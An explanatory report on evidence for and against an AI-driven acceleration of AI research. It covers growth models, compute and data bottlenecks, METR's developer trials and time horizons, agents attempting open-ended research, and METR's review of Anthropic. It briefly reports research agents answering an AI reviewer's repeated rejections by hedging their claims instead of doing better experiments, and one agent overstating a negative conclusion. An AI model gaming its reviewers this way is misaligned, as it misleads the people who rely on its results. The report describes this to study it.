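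The rate of efficiency progress matters more in Tadepalli's simulations than the other five inputs combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress ends in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with only 24% for knowing all five other inputs.

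Tadepalli's estimate of progress in capability (the share of research tasks AI systems can do) looks safer at 3.45. But it depends on how human work is distributed between short and long tasks, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers it to about 1.4. It falls below 1 if, in addition, extra work on one research task cannot make up for a lack of work on another.

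### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research would still need chips to test their ideas. A member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that ten times as much compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. Critics infer that huge numbers of AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to run. Defenders reply that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

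The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how it changes the condition for acceleration when the amount of compute is fixed:

- If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can replace compute. The condition is still that r exceeds 1.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort counts. If labour makes up a third of it, r has to exceed 3.
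- If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find.

The middle case is already demanding. When compute counts as research effort, even the estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year gives an r of only 2.0, well short of 3.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Fixed compute can tightly limit research effort. For example, if compute and labour start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double research effort. An elasticity closer to 1 would raise this limit and leave more room for a temporary burst.

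To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed with the price of compute relative to wages. They assumed that AI had contributed almost nothing to research labour over this period.

The analysis has two versions. The first treats total compute as the input to research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour easily replaces compute. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

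Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. When something gets cheaper and takes a larger share of spending, buyers are substituting it for other things. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so experiments at that scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

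If the price of compute halves while the largest models need ten times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Whether the price of a unit of compute or the price of a full-sized experiment matters depends on how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models.

The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant, but the second analysis is supposed to measure how companies responded when that number changed. They warn that its result could be badly wrong if the ratio has varied. The first analysis has better data, but adding the size of training runs completely changed its result, which should not have happened if it described research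 correctly.

Forethought suggests that AI researchers could get round the bottleneck by learning more from the same chips over time, since better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. This does not help in Whitfill and Wu's second analysis, because the same algorithms also improve the largest models, and the experiments have to keep up with them. Getting steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests would help. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments as it could at full size. Whitfill and Wu treat that ratio as fixed, but a feedback loop in AI research could keep raising it.

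The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field of research depends on how many of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. For AI research, the strength of the compute bottleneck is the least certain of these. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing it directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but they expect this to be expensive. A cheap substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

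### Data from people and the physical world

AI systems also need suitable data to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes an objection from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI. He argues that much of what AI researchers need to know, such as how to choose experiments or coordinate dozens of projects, exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. An AI that learned more efficiently would still lack this information.

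Companies could collect data on how their employees work, but slowly. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks that this would take months to produce enough material, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would then have to work out how to use the data. He expects delays like these to stretch an AI takeoff over several more years.

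Peter McIntyre describes a similar shortage in current training. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. One project trains models to resist prompt-injection attacks, which hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads. The project needs experts in attacking AI systems, and the supply of such experts is limited.

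The main reply is that AI systems can make their own data. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A model can therefore generate many problems and solutions, discard the solutions that fail the check and train its successor on the rest. AI research involves a lot of code, and the companies doing it already employ the relevant experts.

Davidson adds that AI systems might come to need much less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving company Waymo needed vastly more driving data, which shows that learning can be far more efficient. He expects automated researchers to find a more efficient method fairly quickly. If it worked in many digital fields, a small amount of real-world data might be enough to confirm that it worked elsewhere.

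The driving example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers could find the method within months. Another weakness in Davidson's reply is that a new learning method is itself difficult to discover. Reed thinks automated researchers will be weakest at this kind of work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need enormous numbers of examples from human experts in every field they are to master. This objection is strongest against the claim that AI ability will spread rapidly into physical and poorly documented work. It is weaker against a feedback loop in which AI improves only AI software, because tests there are quick and often automatic. Even so, shortages of data could limit the parts of software research that depend on judgement.

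Data also complicates the estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If human experts supplied much of that improvement, the historical efficiency figures overstate the contribution of research, and automating research would not reproduce the same gains. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining data better is probably a one-off gain, but that AI systems could help create the data and environments for later stages of training.

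### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, and to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, but he sees no evidence of a sudden explosion. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his mind.

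On a scale where a loop of strength 1 just sustains itself, Naam's figure implies a present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' main inputs give a much higher strength, about 0.56, so the loop would need to be only 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

The table recalculates their result with one input changed at a time, which shows how a loop could be as weak as Naam believes.

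| Change to the inputs | Strength of the loop | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1.8-fold |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 1.18 | none |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 | 4.8-fold |
| AI has doubled engineers' productivity, not quadrupled it | 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
| AI has raised engineers' productivity 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 7.3-fold |
| Productivity has quadrupled, but labour is a third of research effort | 0.19 | 5.3-fold |

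All of these values are plausible. The 1.4-fold and twofold gains are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The last row may be the most realistic correction. Engineers' fourfold gain applies to their own work, but research also needs compute, which AI does not multiply in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gain in research output should be smaller than the gain on human tasks. So Naam's figure is reasonable for the present, even if engineers are right about how much AI helps them.

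But if the tenfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress and the fourfold productivity gain are both correct, self-sustaining acceleration must have already begun, unless compute or data is holding it back.

The loop's present strength also doesn't show how long it will remain weak. Cunningham and colleagues expect the research value of each extra ECI point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the loop's strength doubled every year, a fivefold shortfall would disappear in about two years and four months, and a tenfold one in about three years and four months. Nobody has established such a trend, but a shortfall of this size is a weaker argument against an explosion in the 2030s than against one next year.

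Naam also thinks a runaway loop would require accelerating returns, probably after a major conceptual breakthrough. If he means that each improvement must make the next one easier to find, his condition is too strict, because r can be above 1 even as ideas get harder to find.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look at research spending and reach a conclusion similar to Naam's. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

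Rising costs are good evidence that AI research has diminishing returns, but they do not by themselves show that r is below 1. Whether costs rise also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The ECI rises by about the same number of points each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, so each point takes more additional compute than the last, even if algorithms are no harder to improve.

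Patel argues that AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics that AI has recently become very good at, because researchers can check the results and give AI systems thousands of rounds of practice. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night, about ten times as fast as a person, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. METR guesses that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

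Patel's estimate is more relevant to the size of a burst than to whether the acceleration would sustain itself. In the simplest growth model, multiplying labour by 50 speeds up research immediately but doesn't change r. If compute for experiments is the tighter limit, much of the extra labour would be spent waiting for results.

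## Tests of AI systems on AI research

Estimates of the feedback loop's current strength rely heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In 2025 METR tested such reports by timing a group of experienced programmers, and found that AI tools slowed them down even though they believed the tools had sped them up.

### Programmers with and without AI

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in their own mature open-source projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

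The AI tools in that trial date from the first half of 2025. In August of that year METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
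| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

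An experiment can miss a large gain if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't speed up the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

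*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high estimate. That is far below the threefold speed-up that the median respondent reported in METR's 2026 survey of AI users. The two figures come from different people doing different work, so the gap doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, but the first trial is a good reason not to take such reports at face value.

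### Two unpublished papers

The developers in METR's trials were maintaining software, and AI research also requires deciding what to investigate and what the results mean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do all of this. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on each question graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

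One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns users of a model for tabular data when new data no longer resembles the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to AI reviewing tools and typeset complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day (included in the six) and to ask for a more readable rewrite. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

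The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and nearly unreadable prose. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed there.

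Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out how this had happened. The agents began well, with hypotheses similar to the human authors' first ideas, but gave up on them too early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The detector agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and spent the remaining time on a paper about why such a detector could not work.

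An AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it listed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This gap between judging research and doing it might be temporary. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents through reinforcement learning. But both papers in this test deserved rejection, so the result doesn't show whether the AI reviewer can tell the difference or would have rejected any paper.

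To check whether the software around the model had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Like the earlier agents, it ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did improve in one respect, by finding real data that had changed over time, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The repeat makes bad software a less likely explanation, though it covered only one of the two questions.

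The test covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report failure. No human researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days, so the test compares days of AI work with months of human work.

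That is the right comparison for the claim that a company can already hand whole research projects to AI, and the result counts against the claim. The result is weaker evidence about how long this limitation will last. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. More reasoning had also already improved the model they did test. In trial runs without the additional reasoning, it produced papers so weak that the team never sent them for review.

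### Research with a score to raise

AI systems do much better when somebody gives them a measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, had AI systems work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models that public benchmarks already measured, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The systems proposed training methods and data that would improve the safety scores without much loss of general ability.

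The AI researchers' best methods reduced the misbehaviour significantly. The improvement carried over to a benchmark that the AI researchers had not worked on and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best AI ones. Starting the AI researchers off with human ideas did not help.

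The comparison was uneven because the people had at most a working day and produced their methods without rounds of testing and revision, while the AI systems were represented by the best methods they had found. A human team with weeks to run experiments might have done much better. The study is stronger evidence that AI systems can improve a model's score on a known problem than that they are better researchers than people.

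Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar result from April 2026. The task was to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Methods were scored by how far they raised the strong model's performance from the weak supervisor's level (0%) toward the level of a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers scored about 23% in roughly a week. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

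Anthropic also gives each new model the same optimisation task. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

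The improvement in eleven months is striking, and AI companies do this kind of work. But the size of the speedup depends on how much waste the original code contained. Engineers have presumably removed much of the waste from the code for a company's largest training runs, so a model that speeds up this exercise 52-fold would not do the same for those runs. Anthropic also doesn't say how much a skilled person would speed up the code in a week.

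AI systems that succeed on measurable problems may not succeed on problems without a good measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI systems safe includes important "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Systematic errors in such work could escape both the AI systems doing it and the people checking it, who would then be confident in a method that doesn't work. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing would not prevent this.

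### How METR measures time horizons

Each of these tests covers one or a few problems. METR's time horizons combine results from many tasks and allow comparisons over several years.

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The human time for each task is the average time taken by the people who succeed at it. The AI system attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the human time to the system's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

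A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks, so a system's chance at a particular task of that length can be well above or below 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

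Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

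The 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. Whether AI appears to have leapt ahead in early 2026 therefore depends on which horizon is used.

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at "at least" 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. To find where the success-rate curve crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. If a system solves most of the longest tasks available, a curve that crosses at 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one that crosses at 60. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that this had already happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which is why the interval for that model is so wide.

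Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR (2026) reports that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the larger collection it adopted in January 2026, and that it used estimates for the rest. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update's main finding was that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but performance was weaker on tasks that need judgement.

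For the question of acceleration, the trend in horizons matters more than any single value. In the 2025 paper, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the newer collection, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. So horizons have been growing faster in percentage terms. This is what an intelligence explosion would look like early on, but it would also happen if companies had increased their spending on training faster than before. METR also fitted a hyperbolic curve, like von Foerster's for population, to results up to March 2025, but an ordinary exponential fitted much better.

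### Objections to the horizon chart

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, praised the care that went into METR's tasks. But in *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objected to the chart's premise that human time measures difficulty. Experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to write one payment-processing program in METR's collection, but a task that takes a person a day is not necessarily hard for a machine. Language models have also failed at quick tasks, such as finding the letters "r" in "strawberry".

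Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to test whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. For these tasks, difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time over most of the range, as METR assumes. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, extra human time adds almost no difficulty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

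This partly supports Marcus. But by Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, so nearly all of the easy stretch falls within those two years. Fithian's correction only slightly reduces the gains since then.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also argues that METR's human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic.

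Errors in the human times would affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long over every task as typical experts would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several variations of the analysis and found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

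Witkin's complaint about realism is the more serious one, and METR accepts most of it. A computer can score every task in the original collection, none involves working with other agents, and few punish mistakes or require the careful use of a scarce resource. METR adds several warnings of its own:

- The human times are those of a newcomer such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster.
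- The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels.
- AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

Results from real work are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, well below what one would expect from benchmark horizons of 12 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that forecasters who extend METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI does in practice. That is a fair criticism of using horizons as a direct measure of useful work, but it doesn't show that progress has stalled,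 since OpenAI's estimated success rate on the same kind of task had doubled from 23% in March.

### Judgement, and the speed of a whole laboratory

In several of these tests, AI systems carried out research well but were poor at judging what was worth doing. Judgement is hard to test because there is often no agreed right answer, but METR and Anthropic have both tried.

For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a model can clear the bar without producing useful designs. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

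Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the human's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly, so a score above 50% does not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, although an AI judged the suggestions.

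Even a perfect test of every task would not show how much faster a laboratory would work. If optimising code takes a tenth of a project's time, making that part 52 times as fast shortens the project by slightly less than 10%. Faster work can also create more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains.

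Anthropic answers that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work. If it is 5%, and AI does the rest without taking up anyone's time, each researcher can direct twenty times as much work, provided there are enough chips for the experiments. This holds even if AI never learns to choose problems. If setting the direction and judging results are half the work, each researcher can direct only twice as much.

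No test has measured how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research of the kind that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at, and how much is steady improvement of a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. METR has tried to measure a whole company's pace from the inside, in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

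## Records from inside AI companies

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how fast the company's models were improving, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some shortage was likely to end it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that the models were improving about twice as fast as before.

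METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw data on how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

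Those measurements matter because anyone tracking progress by public releases would have missed several models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

### Progress at about twice the earlier pace

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

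If each AECI point corresponds to a fixed percentage increase in training compute, as in the public index, then gaining points twice as fast means the percentage growth rate has doubled, which is acceleration even in the strict sense.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this by increasing its training compute faster than before, which makes the result more surprising. Suppose growing compute and better methods each used to contribute half of the yearly gain. If the total has doubled and compute still contributes the same amount, better methods must now contribute three times as much as before. METR likewise writes that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast.

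The size of the speed-up depends on how METR analyses the scores:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Range under alternative assumptions | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about task difficulty produces the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

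METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. Most of the staff on the project settled on about twice the earlier pace, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the speed-up. METR compares the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic may have been unusually slow. If a company normally gains 14 points a year but gains only 10 in a slow year, a gain of 19 the next year looks like a 1.9-fold speed-up, although it is only about 1.4 times the normal pace.

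AECI also measures performance on well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at a different kind of work, including choosing an approach and judging whether the evidence supported a conclusion. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to that kind of work. Anthropic's models also increasingly score near the maximum on its benchmarks, which makes the newest ones harder to compare.

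METR also lists signs that a few growth rates have recently risen further, and that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. So the true acceleration could be higher than 2 as well as lower.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it by 20%. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the figure. One of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

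METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The early acceleration is therefore weak evidence of feedback, even if AI now accounts for most of the acceleration.

AI contributes mainly by assisting people. One researcher told METR that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try far more ideas. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

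This fits the claim that AI speeds up AI research. It does not yet resemble the process Good described, in which machines design their successors, but the feedback between AI and research can strengthen long before people stop taking part in it.

### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR looked for bottlenecks that could prevent further progress within 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithmic progress, compute for training, compute for experiments, or data. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

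This is some evidence against the strongest versions of the compute and data objections. AI assistance could hardly have caused most of a doubling if Anthropic's researchers had already been unable to use more labour without more experiments. If Reed's objection about data is right, there should be delays in passing on knowledge that exists only in people's heads, but METR did not see such delays coming within the year.

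But Anthropic's supply of chips is growing, whereas the condition for self-sustaining acceleration concerns a company whose supply stays fixed. A laboratory that keeps buying compute might never reach the limit that Whitfill and Wu describe, in which case its progress would be no evidence of how tight that limit is. A year is also a short period, and progress could keep accelerating throughout 2027 and still stall in 2028.

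Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several bottlenecks from the public report, which makes this the hardest of the main conclusions for outsiders to assess.

### The evidence outsiders cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that it depended on this evidence but not what the evidence was. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

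Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

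His argument is reasonable if the hidden evidence describes particular research methods. It is less convincing for overall measures, such as how fast Anthropic's algorithms improve, which the growth models need as inputs. An estimate of that rate would help settle whether the loop can sustain itself. METR had such estimates but could not publish them.

A dispute over an earlier document shows what a public version can leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would greatly accelerate AI research. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall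 factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a possibility that the public version gave readers little reason to suspect.

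METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

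A sceptic can reasonably give METR's result less weight than a published dataset, because no one outside the two organisations can repeat the analysis. None of this suggests that METR invented the result.

### Anthropic's own counts and surveys

Anthropic publishes several other measures of how much it relies on AI, and most of them show far larger changes than METR's doubling.

Anthropic's most ambitious record is an index of how much of its research Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from the company's internal data and projected that Claude would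 lead the research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work AI has already taken on. If companies automate the easiest tasks first, the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

The share of code that AI writes has also risen. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share does not measure how much faster engineers work. An engineer could let Claude write every line and still gain nothing if correcting the code took up all the time saved.

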